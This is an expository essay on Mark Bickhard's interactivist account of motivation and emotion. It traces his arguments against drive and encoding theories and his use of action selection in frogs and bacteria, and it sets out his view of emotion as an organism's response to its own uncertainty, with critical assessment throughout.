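# Mark Bickhard's interactive process model of motivation and emotion

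## The view Bickhard rejects: motivation as a separate source of behaviour

Mark Bickhard, a theoretical psychologist and philosopher, argues that motivation is one aspect of how a constantly active system selects what to do next, and that no separate drive or module starts its behaviour. An aspect here is a distinguishable property of the whole process, not a separate part of it, just as a river's speed is not a part of the river. He also argues that emotion is the system's interaction with its own uncertainty about how to proceed.

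Bickhard studied mathematics and statistics before earning a doctorate in human development at the University of Chicago in 1973. According to his *Vita* (2016), he taught educational psychology at the University of Texas at Austin until 1990 and practised as a psychotherapist for much of that time. He then moved to Lehigh University in Pennsylvania, where he holds appointments in philosophy and psychology. He set out the model in *Motivation and Emotion*, a chapter in the collection *The Caldron of Consciousness* (2000). He criticised rival theories more fully in *An Integration of Motivation and Cognition* (2003) and extended the model to child development in *Developmental Normativity and Normative Development* (2006). *The Whole Person* (2025), a book of nearly 500 pages, places the model within a general theory of minds and persons.

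Bickhard calls his general theory interactivism. Its central claim is that representation and other mental phenomena arise from a system's interactions with its environment and its anticipations of how those interactions will go. In the preface to the book, he recalls that his early positions conflicted with standard ones in neighbouring fields, so he had to either give up his own or develop replacements for the standard ones too. He came to motivation in this way, which helps explain why his case against the usual view of it is largely an argument about representation.

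### The case for an energizer

Psychologists commonly define motivation as what energizes and directs behaviour, meaning that it starts or powers an action and steers it toward one end rather than others. Bickhard objects to the idea that motivation energizes behaviour.

The plainest support for the standard view comes from bodily needs such as hunger. A rat that has just eaten ignores food it would have run to get an hour earlier. Its cage is the same, so something in the rat must have changed. In the 1940s the American psychologist Clark Hull called this internal factor a drive, and he tied the drives of hunger and thirst directly to deficits of food and water. When an experimenter withholds food, the rat's responses increase.

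Bodily drives do not explain everything that animals do. Monkeys work at puzzles, many animals explore places that hold no obvious reward, and people stay with a subject for years. To explain such behaviour, the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, who developed self-determination theory, proposed that people have basic psychological needs for competence, autonomy and relatedness. Positing a need for competence, which is a need to experience mastery, groups many behaviours together and yields predictions about others that its proposers did not have in mind. *Perceived Motivational Climates and Employee Energy* notes that researchers apply the theory to work, sport, education and health. A meta-analysis cited in *Leadership Training to Increase Need Satisfaction at Work* linked employees' sense that their needs are satisfied to favourable attitudes, well-being, motivation and behaviour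 on the job.

The view has active defenders. In *Beyond reductionism*, Sheldon and Ryan (2025) argue that nobody can explain what energizes human behaviour without considering "what people are trying to do". They were responding to *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher-order behavior*, in which Murayama and Jach (2025) say psychologists should model the computations underlying such motives rather than treat the motives as black boxes.

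This is a good record of prediction, but it is weaker evidence for a separate source of energy. The workplace findings connect the satisfaction of needs with what people do and feel, and the same connection would appear if "need for competence" were just a convenient name for a pattern in how people choose their activities. Hunger is the stronger case, because low blood sugar is a definite bodily condition with definite effects. Bickhard's model includes this condition. A level of blood sugar can serve as a set point, an internal condition that regulates activity without having to represent anything, but he denies that the animal would otherwise be at rest.

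### Encodingism

Bickhard uses the term "encodingism" for the assumption that all representation consists of inner items that correspond to things in the world. He traces it to the ancient image of a signet ring pressing its shape into wax, and finds it in John Locke's picture of the mind as blank paper and in present-day talk of sensory encoding. On this assumption, a person sees a table by being in an inner state that tables produce, and thinks about tables by manipulating such states.

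In the 2003 paper, Bickhard explains how this picture leads theorists to posit an energizer. "A bank of encoded representations is inert," he writes. Perception can fill the bank, reasoning can rearrange its contents and language can pass them on to other people, and a system that did all this would count as a complete cognitive system without ever acting. Since animals do act, the theorist adds an action module that reads from the bank, then adds motivation to switch the module on at the right moments and direct it toward suitable outcomes. The theory of the representations puts little constraint on how the motivating part should use them, so the theorist has to improvise the connection. Bickhard thinks such a design is unlikely because cognition and motivation evolved together and still develop together in each child.

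The derivation applies to psychologies based on symbols, but not everyone who believed in energizers had such a psychology. Hull was a behaviourist whose drives required no stored symbols, and Bickhard's own example of an energizing theory is Freud's. Bickhard traces these theories more broadly to the view that the mind is a kind of substance or structure. Anyone who holds that view will take rest as the mind's normal condition and look for a cause of every change, whereas anyone who thinks of the mind as a process will expect change and look for a cause of stability. Chemists once explained fire by a substance, phlogiston, and later by the process of combustion. Bickhard thinks most students of the mind have not yet made the same change from substance to process, and that the history of science creates a strong presumption in favour of process. He also argues against encodingism directly.

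One of these arguments starts from Morse code, in which three dots stand for the letter s. The code is useful because dots, unlike letters, can be sent along a telegraph wire. It works only for someone who already knows the dots, the letter and the rule that joins them, and that knowledge is itself representation. So the dots get all their meaning from the letter. If every representation in the mind were a code, each would have to get its meaning from another, without end. An inner interpreter who already understood the code could stop this regress, but that understanding is what needed explaining.

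Bickhard (2009), in *The interactivist model*, argues that even a natural correspondence, such as that between a table and a brain state, is informative only to someone who already knows about it, as with an invented code like Morse. He gives the example of neutrinos. A count of neutrinos in a mine varies with fusion in the sun whether or not anyone has agreed on a code, but physicists can learn about fusion from the count only because they already know about neutrinos, fusion and how the two are related. The same applies to activity in the optic nerve. Natural correspondences are also far too plentiful. Brain activity that corresponds to a table also corresponds to the light in front of the eyes, to the table a moment ago and to the growth of the trees that supplied the wood, so the correspondence alone does not single out the table.

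I would be too quick to conclude that correspondence has no part in representation.

The argument shows that correspondence alone is not enough. A theorist can accept that and look for a further condition, such as how an organism uses the correspondence.

Bickhard's other argument is that a theory of representation based on correspondence cannot explain error. If an inner state represents cows because it corresponds to cows, then the representation is correct when the correspondence holds and does not exist when it fails, so it can never be false. But a person who sees a horse on a dark night and takes it for a cow has a false representation. A theory of representation must allow for correct, incorrect and absent representations, and a correspondence that is either present or absent allows only for correct and absent ones.

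### Dretske, Millikan and Fodor on error

The philosophers Fred Dretske, Ruth Millikan and Jerry Fodor each proposed an account of how a state can represent something that is absent. For Dretske, learning fixes what a state represents. The state comes to control a movement because it indicated a condition the movement needed to succeed, and it can still represent that condition when the condition is absent. Millikan gives evolutionary history the same role. A diseased kidney still has the function of filtering blood because selection favoured ancestral kidneys that filtered it, and a representation can fail in a similar sense. Fodor appeals to a one-way dependence. Horses on dark nights set off the state that represents cows only because cows do, while cows would set it off even if horses never did.

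These are real answers to the two-case argument. In the 2009 paper, Bickhard grants that Millikan's theory can account for error as such, since content fixed in the past can fail to match the present. He objects that the organism cannot discover the mismatch. It would need access to its own content, which depends on its ancestors' history, on its own training or, for Fodor, on what would happen in circumstances that may never arise. It would also have to compare that content with what is in front of it, and access to what is in front of it is what a theory of representation was supposed to explain. An outside observer could make the comparison, but the observer's representations would need explaining in turn. Animals do sometimes correct themselves, and Bickhard argues that no system could learn from its mistakes unless it could detect them itself.

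He also objects to the particular theories. He challenges the appeal to evolutionary history with a thought experiment that Millikan had discussed, in which a lion springs into existence as a molecule-for-molecule copy of a lion in a zoo. The copy has no ancestors, so on Millikan's theory its heart and kidneys have no functions, although they do everything that the zoo lion's organs do. He challenges Fodor with the example of a poison that mimics a neurotransmitter. The poison's ability to dock at the receptor depends on the neurotransmitter's ability to do so, and not the reverse, yet the neuron has not represented anything falsely.

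A defender of Millikan can reply to the lion example that an organ's function concerns why such organs exist, and need not affect what the organ does next. The demand that error be detectable is harder to dismiss for action, because an animal that chooses what to do needs some way to find out that a choice has failed.

### The flame and the bacterium

Bickhard's own account begins with something much more basic than belief: two ways in which things last. An atom lasts if nothing disturbs it, perhaps for as long as the universe has existed. Flames and organisms are far-from-equilibrium systems, which exist only while energy and matter keep flowing through them, so a flame in a sealed jar goes out.

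A candle flame helps keep itself burning. Its heat melts the wax, which climbs the wick, and then vaporizes the wax so that it can burn. The heat also creates an air current that brings in oxygen and carries away waste. Bickhard calls such a process self-maintaining. But a flame can only burn, so it cannot switch to another activity when the wax runs low.

Bickhard uses the term recursive self-maintenance for a system's ability to keep itself going by switching between activities as conditions change. A bacterium has this ability. In an example Bickhard takes from the psychologist Donald Campbell, a bacterium keeps swimming if it is heading toward more sugar, but if it is heading toward less, it stops and tumbles for a moment before swimming again. Lundh (2025), in *Book Review*, quotes the passage of *The Whole Person* in which Bickhard lists what this requires: a means of detecting the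 direction of the gradient, even if fallibly, the ability to swim and to tumble, and a way of switching between them.

The bacterium's selection of a direction can succeed or fail. Swimming toward sugar helps keep the bacterium in existence, so by Bickhard's definition it serves a function for the bacterium, while swimming away from sugar does not. This standard comes from the system's own need for upkeep, so no designer or observer has to supply it. The flame's air current also serves a function in this sense, but a flame makes no selection that could be mistaken.

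Philosophers use "normativity" to mean the capacity to succeed or fail, or to be true or false. In the 2006 chapter, Bickhard also finds a primitive form of truth and falsity in the bacterium. Its swimming presupposes that it is in the kind of surroundings where swimming helps, although the bacterium knows nothing of sugar or gradients. If it swims toward saccharin, which tastes sweet to people but does not feed the bacterium, the presupposition is false. In this example, then, the bacterium can select correctly, select incorrectly, or make no selection.

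David Hume's argument about facts and values is an obstacle to any such account. On the usual reading, no conclusion about what ought to be can follow from premises that state only what is. Bickhard replies that the argument depends on a narrow view of definition, in which every new term abbreviates older ones and can be translated back into them. The axioms of geometry instead define "point" and "line" through the relations between them, without providing a phrase that could replace either word. Bickhard acknowledges that this reply only removes an obstacle and that the positive account still has to be built. A critic can fairly ask why continuing to exist should count as success. In 2009, Bickhard claims only that a contribution is functional relative to the system whose stability it supports, not that stability is itself normative.

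The bacterium does not yet pass the test that Bickhard sets for his rivals, because nothing in the example lets it detect its mistake if it swims toward saccharin. To detect the mistake, an organism would need an internal indication of what outcome to expect. If it has several such indications at once, it must also select among them.

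## Motivation as the selection of what to do next

A bacterium can manage without indications because it only switches between swimming and tumbling, and the sugar gradient triggers one or the other. Larger animals usually have many possible actions at once. Bickhard calls the problem of choosing a system's next action from several possible ones "action selection", and his account of motivation builds on his solution to it.

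### The fly and the hawk's shadow

In the 2000 chapter, Bickhard uses a frog to work out the solution. The frog sees a fly, so it could flick its tongue in a certain direction and eat. It also sees the shadow of a hawk, so it could jump into the water. A fixed rule that shadows override flies would settle this case, but an animal with dozens of possible actions would need a great many such rules, and even a sensible action often fails.

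Bickhard therefore puts a step between sensing and acting. For each action, what the frog sees sets up an internal state, called an indication, that marks the action as possible now and links it to its expected internal outcomes. The frog can then select between the actions before doing either. For the tongue flick, the expected outcome is the frog's own internal state when it has caught something and is eating.

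The frog uses these outcomes to select an action that bears on a current goal, which may be no more than a set point for blood sugar. Low blood sugar favours the tongue flick because eating will raise it. The same mechanism explains why a rat ignores food after a meal. The food still sets up an indication of eating, but the rat's blood sugar no longer favours acting on it.

Suppose there is no hawk, and the frog flicks at the fly and misses. It ends up in a different internal state from the one linked to the flick. The frog can detect this mismatch without needing an observer who can see both the frog and the fly. The mismatch then affects what the frog selects next. It might flick again, or move to a place where the flies are slower or more numerous.

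None of this requires the frog to understand what it is doing. *Is Cognition an Autonomous Subsystem?* (Bickhard, 1997) shows this by describing how a programmer could build an indication from ordinary parts. A pointer is the stored address of something else in a computer's memory. One pointer leads to a subroutine and so marks that action as available, while others lead to the internal states in which the subroutine should end. If the program runs the subroutine and ends in some other state, it has an error it can act on.

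Bickhard thinks an animal continuously prepares itself for the next stretch of interaction, a process he calls microgenesis. This preparation is itself the indication, and he does not think that brains also contain pointers. An error occurs when the animal is unprepared for what happens.

### How indications form a web

An animal's indications depend on how its earlier interactions turned out. Suppose a frog's scan of its surroundings can end in one of two internal states, A or B. If it ends in A, the scan has distinguished these surroundings from any that would have produced B. As Bickhard explains in the 2003 paper, the frog needs only a link, learned or inborn, from A to a tongue flick that leads to eating. It does not need to know what A-type surroundings have in common.

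For Bickhard, A only sorts the frog's surroundings into a type, and the frog's representation lies in what A indicates the frog can do there. An encodingist would instead take A itself to represent the fly.

State A may indicate several actions at once, each with several possible outcomes, and each outcome may indicate further actions. Lundh quotes a passage of *The Whole Person* in which a frog may bring new chances to eat within range by moving slightly to the left. The frog also keeps these links when it is not using them, so it retains the link from A to eating even underwater, where it makes no scan that could end in A. In this way an animal builds a large web of conditional indications.

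Bickhard uses such webs to explain how a child represents an object, an idea he credits to the developmental psychologist Jean Piaget. A child can view and handle a toy block in many ways, and can get from any of these to any other, perhaps by turning the block first. This pattern survives when someone puts the block in a toy box or carries it to another room, but not when someone crushes or burns it. To represent the block as an object, the child needs only this stable pattern of possible interactions and no theory of what blocks are made of.

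### Truth and falsity for the frog

Bickhard argues that this account of action selection is already an account of representation. A frog with an active indication of a tongue flick implicitly takes its surroundings to be of a kind in which flicking leads to eating. The indication is false if the surroundings are not of that kind, and the frog can detect this if the flick ends in none of the expected outcomes. It does so by comparing the internal state it has reached with the ones it expected, without having to compare an inner picture with the fly. Bickhard found this kind of system-detectable error missing from the theories of Millikan, Dretske and Fodor.

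*Interactivism Imagined (2026)*, a paper on the place of imagination in Bickhard's theory, adds a case in which someone tosses a pebble toward the frog. The frog flicks its tongue, but there is nothing to eat, so its indication was false. The frog may discover the error on contact, but if the pebble went down just as a fly does, the frog would reach the expected state and not detect the error.

Bickhard could still call the indication false, because he ties the success of an action to the organism's well-being as well as to its goals. An indication could then be false without the organism detecting it, as when a bacterium swims toward saccharin. Bickhard's collaborator Robert Campbell (2014), in *Giving Naturalism a Chance*, adds that such a bacterium cannot, as far as anyone knows, learn to tell saccharin from sugar. The frog is somewhat better off because its blood sugar will not rise,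 but by then it may be unable to connect this failure with the pebble. The model therefore explains how an animal can detect some of its errors, and Bickhard claims only that some organisms can detect error some of the time.

One could accept this account of the frog without calling any of it representation. The psychologist James Gibson held that animals perceive affordances, meaning what their surroundings offer them for action, and he rejected mental representation altogether. Lundh notes that Gibson's view is close to Bickhard's. Bickhard still uses the term "representation" because indications can be true or false, but he calls this a primitive form of it, suited to flatworms and perhaps frogs.

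### One thing rather than another

Bickhard argues that a theory of motivation must explain why an organism does one thing rather than another. Organisms are far-from-equilibrium systems, and one that stopped interacting with its surroundings would die. "Living beings cannot do nothing," he writes in the 2000 chapter. He therefore thinks psychologists have been wrong to treat as basic the question of what makes an organism do something rather than nothing. The answer to that question would be an energizer, something that moves an otherwise inactive organism to act.

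That is the problem of action selection. An organism might solve it as the frog in the earlier example does, by anticipating what it could do and selecting from what it anticipates. Bickhard identifies representation with the anticipating and motivation with the selecting, and he regards them as two aspects of one process. In the 1997 paper, he compares them to the circle and the rectangle that a cylinder looks like from different angles. In 2003, he adds that representation evolved to serve selection.

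Living things are always active in the sense that they metabolise, but metabolism is not behaviour. A frog can sit motionless for an hour while its cells work, and a psychologist will still want to know why it then jumps. Bickhard could reply that sitting still is also something a frog can select, perhaps because it keeps the frog hidden, so the jump is still a selection of one activity over another. He also makes the stronger claim that the nervous system's processes keep seeking successful interactions even when pain or hunger is not driving them. This does not follow from the fact that organisms need a flow of energy.

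Bickhard seems to accept that even a constantly active animal has to begin each particular act. In *The Whole Person*, as quoted by Lundh, he describes a frog choosing between a fly and a worm, and says that selection replaces triggering "as initiator of interaction". Selection therefore starts the tongue flick, but in a frog that is already active. Psychologists who use "energize" to mean only that motivation initiates particular acts disagree with him less than his criticism suggests.

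### Are goals already representations?

The frog selects its actions according to its goals, and it is natural to think of a goal as a representation of something the animal wants. But Bickhard explains representation in terms of goals, so his account would be circular if every goal were a representation.

Bickhard replies that a goal in its most basic sense is only a set point. An organism can detect whether its blood sugar is above a threshold and switch activities accordingly, and detecting a condition does not require representing it. He answers a similar worry about expected outcomes in the same way. An organism would have to represent an outcome in the outside world, but it needs only something like a pointer to an outcome inside itself. Once an organism has representations, it can use them in its goals, as people do when they plan a journey.

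This reply works well for hunger but is harder to apply to the hawk, because no obvious internal quantity returns to normal when the frog jumps into the water. Bickhard's treatment of pain suggests what he might say. In the 2000 chapter, he describes an animal receiving shocks through the floor of its cage, which it can deal with successfully only by getting off the floor. The hawk's shadow might likewise produce an internal state that only escape ends. Evolution would have to supply this response, since a frog that is caught doesn't survive to learn it.

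That would keep representation out of the frog's goals, but it would not explain how the frog ranks escape above food. In his 2003 paper, Bickhard says that an expected outcome should meet "heuristic criteria" for progress toward a goal. Neither that paper nor the 2000 chapter gives a rule for choosing between two goals that are served by different actions.

### Specialized systems in the brain

Some parts of the brain have a special role in motivation. The hypothalamus, for instance, helps regulate hunger and thirst, and damage to it can make an animal overeat or stop eating. This looks like evidence for a separate motivational system, an idea Bickhard rejects.

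Bickhard accepts that specialized motivational systems can exist. In the 2003 paper, he writes that representation and motivation are not "foundationally" distinct subsystems, choosing that word because evolution can later produce parts that are relatively devoted to one function. He compares them to the senses. Animals both detect and manipulate things when they interact with their surroundings, and sensory systems have specialized in detecting. In the 1997 paper, he writes that specialized motivational systems occur only in complex organisms. One would expect this if they developed from a simpler arrangement in which motivation was not a separate part.

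The concession weakens his comparison with the cylinder. Nobody can remove the circle from a cylinder and keep the rectangle, but brain damage can remove much of an animal's interest in food and leave it able to see and move. To that extent, motivation in such an animal has parts of its own, so the comparison fits a flatworm better than a rat.

Bickhard can still maintain that the specialized parts work by selecting among anticipated actions, and that fully explaining them therefore requires explaining what the animal anticipates. Someone who believes in an independent drive would reject this claim. But both sides can accept that a brain region is specialized for motivation, so finding such a region will not settle the disagreement.

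### How hard an organism works

Suppose two rats press the same lever for food, one at a leisurely pace and the other frantically. Both have selected the same action, and neither needed anything to make it active, since each would have been doing something anyway. These facts do not explain why one rat works so much harder.

Psychologists still debate whether motivation has an energizing function distinct from its directing one. Murayama and Jach aimed their critique mainly at energization. *Needed (2025)*, a commentary on their article, largely agrees with their basic premises but calls for careful attention to both energization and direction. Andrew Elliot had already defended keeping both in *Energization and Direction Are Both Essential Parts of Motivation* (2023).

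The debate reveals a gap in Bickhard's argument, which does not explain what powers an animal's behaviour. His point about constant activity shows only that nothing has to start the behaviour, and the selection he proposes instead explains its direction.

Bickhard comes closest to explaining how vigorously an organism acts when he discusses urgent needs. In the 2000 chapter, he says that when inputs such as pain or hunger demand an organism's full resources, the activities that deal with them "will dominate". *Interactivism Imagined* reports that in the 2025 book he says danger, pain and hunger can override curiosity if they are powerful enough. These remarks help explain which activity wins. But feeding may win in both a slightly hungry rat and a starving one, and the remarks do not explain how fast either rat will press a lever for food.

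Bickhard could treat effort as another case of selection. A fast press and a slow press are different interactions with different outcomes, and he says that successful interaction depends on the timing of actions as well as their sequence. Persistence could consist in repeatedly selecting the same action over its rivals. This reply would need graded quantities, such as how far blood sugar has fallen and how much harder a faster press would be for the rat, whereas the set point in his 2003 example is a threshold that the organism either meets or does not. Bickhard does not provide these quantities, so the objection remains unanswered, although nothing in his texts rules out an answer.

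### Goals about goals

Bickhard's central claim has changed little since 2000, but he has extended it to more complex motives. One is extrinsic motivation, which means doing something for a separate outcome, as when a student works through a dull textbook to qualify for a job. In a note to the 2003 paper, Bickhard says that extrinsic motivation follows directly from hierarchies of goals. The student reads the textbook to pass an exam, and wants to pass the exam to qualify. Explaining why the student chooses an unrewarding activity therefore requires no additional source of motivation.

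The note also mentions goals about other goals, which Bickhard finds more interesting. The same student might want to stop choosing work only for the money. To have this goal, the student must be able to represent their existing goals. On Bickhard's account, a system that interacts with the world cannot represent itself, so representing those goals takes a second level that interacts with the first much as the first interacts with its surroundings. He explains the idea of number similarly. A child who always tries three times before giving up follows a pattern that involves the number three, but only a second level could represent that number.

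Campbell defines values as goals about goals, and metavalues as values about values. He argues that once a species has evolved a second level, its members can develop further levels without any new physical system. *Interactivism Imagined* illustrates the sequence with a toddler who tries to please a parent without being aware of that goal. Later the child adopts an explicit strategy of not making the father unhappy, and later still may form a judgment such as "I should be more creative".

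*The Whole Person* keeps motivation in the same place in the theory. In the contents list, Bickhard puts it directly after "Aspects and Specializations", and he returns to "Higher Order Motivation" in a later chapter on the human mind. According to *Interactivism Imagined*, he still describes motivation as selection and not as a drive, with processes inside and outside the person competing for control of thinking as well as action. On this view, if someone absorbed in a mathematical problem smells smoke, the shift in their thoughts is as much a matter of motivation as their walk to the kitchen.

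## Emotion as a response to one's own uncertainty, and the motives it produces

An animal has to learn many of the anticipations it uses to select actions, and Bickhard bases his account of emotion on an explanation of how it learns them.

### A minimal rule for learning

In the 2000 chapter, Bickhard proposes that an animal's way of interacting becomes more stable when its anticipations succeed, so it will do much the same when it next meets those conditions. If the anticipations fail, that stability decreases and the animal will try something else next time. This rule acts on microgenesis, the animal's continuous preparation for what comes next.

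The animal produces variations in its behaviour and keeps the ones that work, rather than having the right behaviour imposed on it by the world. Bickhard adds in the 2003 paper that later trials can build on earlier successes, which is why a student has to learn algebra before calculus and why a bad start in a subject can make the rest of it harder. He accepts that most learning in mammals is more complex, because mammals also learn rules of thumb about what to try.

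Bickhard uses the minimal rule to explain three familiar kinds of learning. In habituation, an animal gradually stops responding to something that keeps happening, such as a repeated tone. The brain can inhibit some of the signals that reach it, so the animal can deal with the tone just by anticipating it and cancelling it out, and this response becomes stable once it works. Bickhard writes that a simple tone then gets no further than the first cochlear nucleus, an early relay in the hearing pathway, while cancelling a more complex tone may require some help from the temporal lobe.

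If an experimenter lowers the volume of the tone, the animal becomes alert again. This is good evidence that the animal was anticipating a tone of a certain loudness, because a pathway that had shut down should block a quieter tone at least as well.

Bickhard's second case is classical conditioning. Suppose the animal in the cage with the electrified floor now hears a tone before each shock. Cancelling out the tone is no longer enough, because pain follows, and Bickhard treats pain, at least to a first approximation, as an input that an animal cannot successfully interact with. The animal's behaviour therefore becomes stable only when it responds to the tone by getting off the floor.

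The explanation depends on this treatment of pain. If success required only accurate anticipation, a rat that stayed put and correctly expected every shock would be succeeding, and it would go on staying put. Bickhard avoids this result by tying success to the animal's goals as well as its anticipations, and by assuming from the start that pain prevents success. The rule therefore already includes something close to what other psychologists call punishment.

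The example also fits avoidance learning better than classical conditioning. Ivan Pavlov's dogs received food whether or not they salivated at the signal, whereas Bickhard's animal escapes the shock only if it moves. To account for Pavlov's dogs, Bickhard could argue that salivating successfully prepares them for food, but he does not make this argument in the chapter.

The third case is instrumental conditioning, in which an animal learns to do something because of its result. Low blood sugar produces an input to the brain, perhaps through the hypothalamus. The brain can't deal with this input by inhibiting it, but the animal can by eating. Depending on the surroundings, a person might open a refrigerator or a wild animal might hunt, and each behaviour becomes stable in the conditions where it works.

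### The tiger on the path

When a creature that can only act and learn meets a tiger for the first time, it has no clear anticipations of how to interact with the tiger, so its preparation for what to do next remains incomplete. This incomplete preparation is interactive uncertainty. The creature can only try things and see whether they work, which is a poor method when the first error may be fatal. In Bickhard's example, it might wiggle its foot or attempt a handshake.

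The creature's learning process already registers the uncertainty because learning serves to correct it, but the part of the creature that interacts with the world doesn't receive this signal. Bickhard proposes that in more complex animals, a copy of the signal goes back into this part as an input. The animal can then interact with its own uncertainty much as it interacts with a tone or low blood sugar, and by the same learning rule it will keep the responses that tend to work. For example, after some encounters with less dangerous animals, it may learn to run from anything large and strange, so that it already has a response when it meets a tiger.

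Bickhard's proposal is that emotions are these interactions with one's own uncertainty.

An animal could learn to run from large things without a signal of its own uncertainty, because it can see how large they are. But it can't see strangeness in the same way. A tiger looks the same to a hiker and to its keeper, but it is strange to the hiker, who has no anticipations ready for it. The signal would provide the information that those anticipations are missing. This is a good reason to think such a signal would be useful, but it doesn't establish whether brains have one or whether it produces what people call emotions.

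Lundh reports that *The Whole Person* presents emotion as the third of four steps in evolution, after interactive knowing and learning, and before reflective consciousness. In 2000, Bickhard suggested that the minimal version might apply to reptiles. He expects evolution to have supplied some basic emotional responses, since an animal that had to learn all of them would often learn too late. But he denies that every other emotion must be a blend of the basic ones. People can learn new ways of sorting and handling uncertain situations, including some specific to a culture.

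### Negative and positive emotions

For Bickhard, an emotion is positive if the animal anticipates resolving its uncertainty and negative if it anticipates failing to. The uncertainty can then produce more uncertainty. Someone who feels their heart race on a crowded train may not know what to do, and then not know what to do about not knowing. Bickhard describes this runaway process as a kind of panic attack and treats it as the clearest example of a negative emotion.

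If the animal strongly anticipates resolving its uncertainty, the emotion is positive. For example, a student who does not know how to solve a mathematics problem may enjoy working on it because they know how to find out. The uncertainty can also be resolved almost at once, as when someone walks in on their own surprise party.

In the 2003 paper, Bickhard distinguishes negative emotions by the strategies people use when they anticipate failure. Fear might involve getting away, for instance, and anger might involve attacking the obstacle. He thinks children begin with a general state of arousal, which divides into positive and negative forms before the negative form divides into fear, anger and others. Guilt may not develop until about the age of four, when he thinks children become able to reflect on themselves.

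The model needs only small changes to cover moods and attitudes. An emotion usually concerns something in particular, such as the tiger. A mood is a similar process without a particular focus, so an anxious person may be unsure how to proceed in general. An attitude is a readiness to have certain emotions about a certain kind of thing, such as dogs or examinations, and someone can have it without feeling those emotions at the moment. Bickhard regards these differences as matters of degree and places depression somewhere between a mood and an emotion.

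### Evaluation as part of representation

Many psychologists hold that emotion depends on appraisal, an evaluation of what a situation means for one's goals. Bickhard agrees that emotion involves evaluation but denies that the evaluation has to be a separate step. It is separate in a simple version of the appraisal view, where a hiker who meets a tiger first represents the tiger and then judges that it is dangerous.

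Bickhard thinks encodingism makes evaluation a separate problem from representation. If a hiker represents a tiger by having an inner item that corresponds to it, that item alone doesn't determine whether the tiger is good or bad for the hiker, so some other process has to judge that. But if the hiker represents the tiger by anticipating interactions with it, a breakdown in those anticipations is already an evaluation of the hiker's situation.

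Treating emotion as a response to uncertainty explains how an animal could evaluate its situation without making a judgment about it. The evaluation includes only that the animal does not know how to proceed and whether it expects to find out. An insult and a falling rock may both leave someone unsure what to do, but the insult makes them angry and the rock frightens them. Bickhard explains such differences by saying that people learn to distinguish kinds of uncertain situations. An appraisal theorist could fairly say that sorting situations this way is what appraisal means.

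Bickhard's model and appraisal theory may be compatible. Xenakis, Arnellos and Darzentas (2012), in *The Functional Role of Emotions*, combined his model of representation with appraisal theory to explain basic aesthetic emotions. They proposed one subsystem for heuristic learning and another for aesthetic appraisal. Together, these produce an emotion that strengthens or weakens the person's anticipation of resolving the uncertainty. Bickhard could accept such subsystems as later specializations, as he does for motivation.

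### How curiosity could arise without a drive

If resolving uncertainty is a success, people should come to seek uncertainty that they can resolve. Bickhard derives curiosity from three premises. The nervous system stays active even when neither hunger nor pain is directing it, learning stabilizes successful ways of interacting, and an emotional interaction succeeds when the person anticipates resolving the uncertainty.

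Over time, people will tend toward activities in which they meet uncertainty and expect to resolve it. Resolving it usually means learning something. Once they do, the activity no longer offers that uncertainty, so they look for more elsewhere. Bickhard says curiosity, mastery motivation, competence motivation and aesthetic motivation are names people give to various forms of this tendency. All are emergent motivations, meaning they result from activity, learning and emotion working together and need no drives of their own.

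The account predicts that people will seek tasks they have not yet mastered but expect to. Someone choosing among puzzles should pass over those they can already solve and those they expect to fail at. The choice should depend on what they have learned to expect. Bickhard gives the example of two people who face the same mathematics problems, one of whom has learned to find them fun while the other has learned to expect frustration. An experimenter could test the prediction by changing people's confidence while keeping the puzzles the same.

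Interest should also change as people learn. A toddler enjoys picking and throwing grass until the novelty wears off, but may find grass fascinating again years later as a botanist, because there are new ways to explore it. Some things offer more to explore than others. Adults soon tire of nursery rhymes but, in Bickhard's view, can always hear something new in Beethoven's Ninth Symphony.

People who follow such interests tend to choose activities that suit their talents, and so develop them. Some psychologists treat this tendency to fulfil one's potential as a motive in itself. Bickhard regards it mostly as a consequence of many separate choices, none of which need have had that goal.

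Bickhard's account and theories that posit a need for competence both predict a preference for moderately hard tasks, so finding that preference would not show that Bickhard is right. Their predictions differ more clearly for people who have nearly always failed at a kind of task. Bickhard's account implies that these people should lose their curiosity about it, while a need-for-competence theory implies that their need should remain and go unmet.

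Very young babies are a harder case for Bickhard, because they often look longer at a new pattern than at a familiar one before they have had much chance to learn that they can resolve uncertainty. He could suppose that this interest evolved, as the basic emotions did. Curiosity would then be partly inborn and would not result entirely from activity, learning and emotion.

The derivation also has a gap. Learning stabilizes every successful way of interacting, including those that involve no uncertainty. Bickhard says that people seek positive emotions because they seek successful interactions in general, but this doesn't explain why someone who could tap a finger on a table all day without failing would attempt a difficult crossword instead. He needs a further premise, perhaps that resolving uncertainty is a greater success than avoiding it, or that complete predictability is unpleasant.

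### Beauty and creative work

Bickhard says little about aesthetic motivation beyond his musical examples, but Ioannis Xenakis and Argyris Arnellos have developed the idea much further. In *Aesthetic perception and its minimal content* (2014), they argue that no object is aesthetic in itself. They note that the painter Francis Bacon worked in a chaotic studio, and that some people feel productive in such a place while others feel unable to do anything there. People's feelings about the room depend on what they anticipate doing in it. At its simplest, they argue, aesthetic perception is an indication of a possible interaction together with an emotional evaluation of it.

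Xenakis and Arnellos extend this to creativity in *Relating creativity to aesthetics through learning and development* (2025). Someone working on a new idea can't know where it will lead. A designer with six rough sketches of a chair, for instance, has to decide which to pursue before knowing whether any will work. Xenakis and Arnellos propose that an aesthetic sense of possible future interactions reduces this uncertainty and so guides the person toward some ideas over others. The person's sense of what is promising also changes as they learn from the work. Xenakis and Arnellos argue that theories that assign aesthetic response to a separate mental module cannot explain this change. Bickhard similarly objects to separate modules for motivation.

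Bickhard's account supports the view that the pleasure of art comes from actively turning uncertainty into meaning. *Uncertainty as a Gateway to Beauty*, a paper on art appreciation, also proposes this view. The main rival view, which the paper traces to theories of processing fluency and prediction, is that people like what they can process easily and predict successfully. One difficulty for Bickhard's account is that people replay songs they know by heart. He could say that a rich piece of music always has more to offer, as he does of Beethoven, but this is less convincing for a simple tune.

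Other theories can also explain a liking for manageable uncertainty. *Order and change in art* reaches a similar conclusion from active inference, the theory that organisms act and perceive to reduce errors in their predictions. It proposes that art gives people challenges they can overcome, and that overcoming them builds trust that lets them take on more uncertainty. If people do like such challenges, this supports Bickhard's general idea but does not show that his theory of representation is needed to explain it.

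### Grief, dread and disgust

In the chapter, Bickhard cites other people's research on conditioning and emotion but reports no experiments of his own. He describes microgenesis only in outline and gives no way to measure how uncertain an animal is apart from observing its emotions. For now, the main way to test his claim that all emotions involve uncertainty is to look for emotions that seem to lack it.

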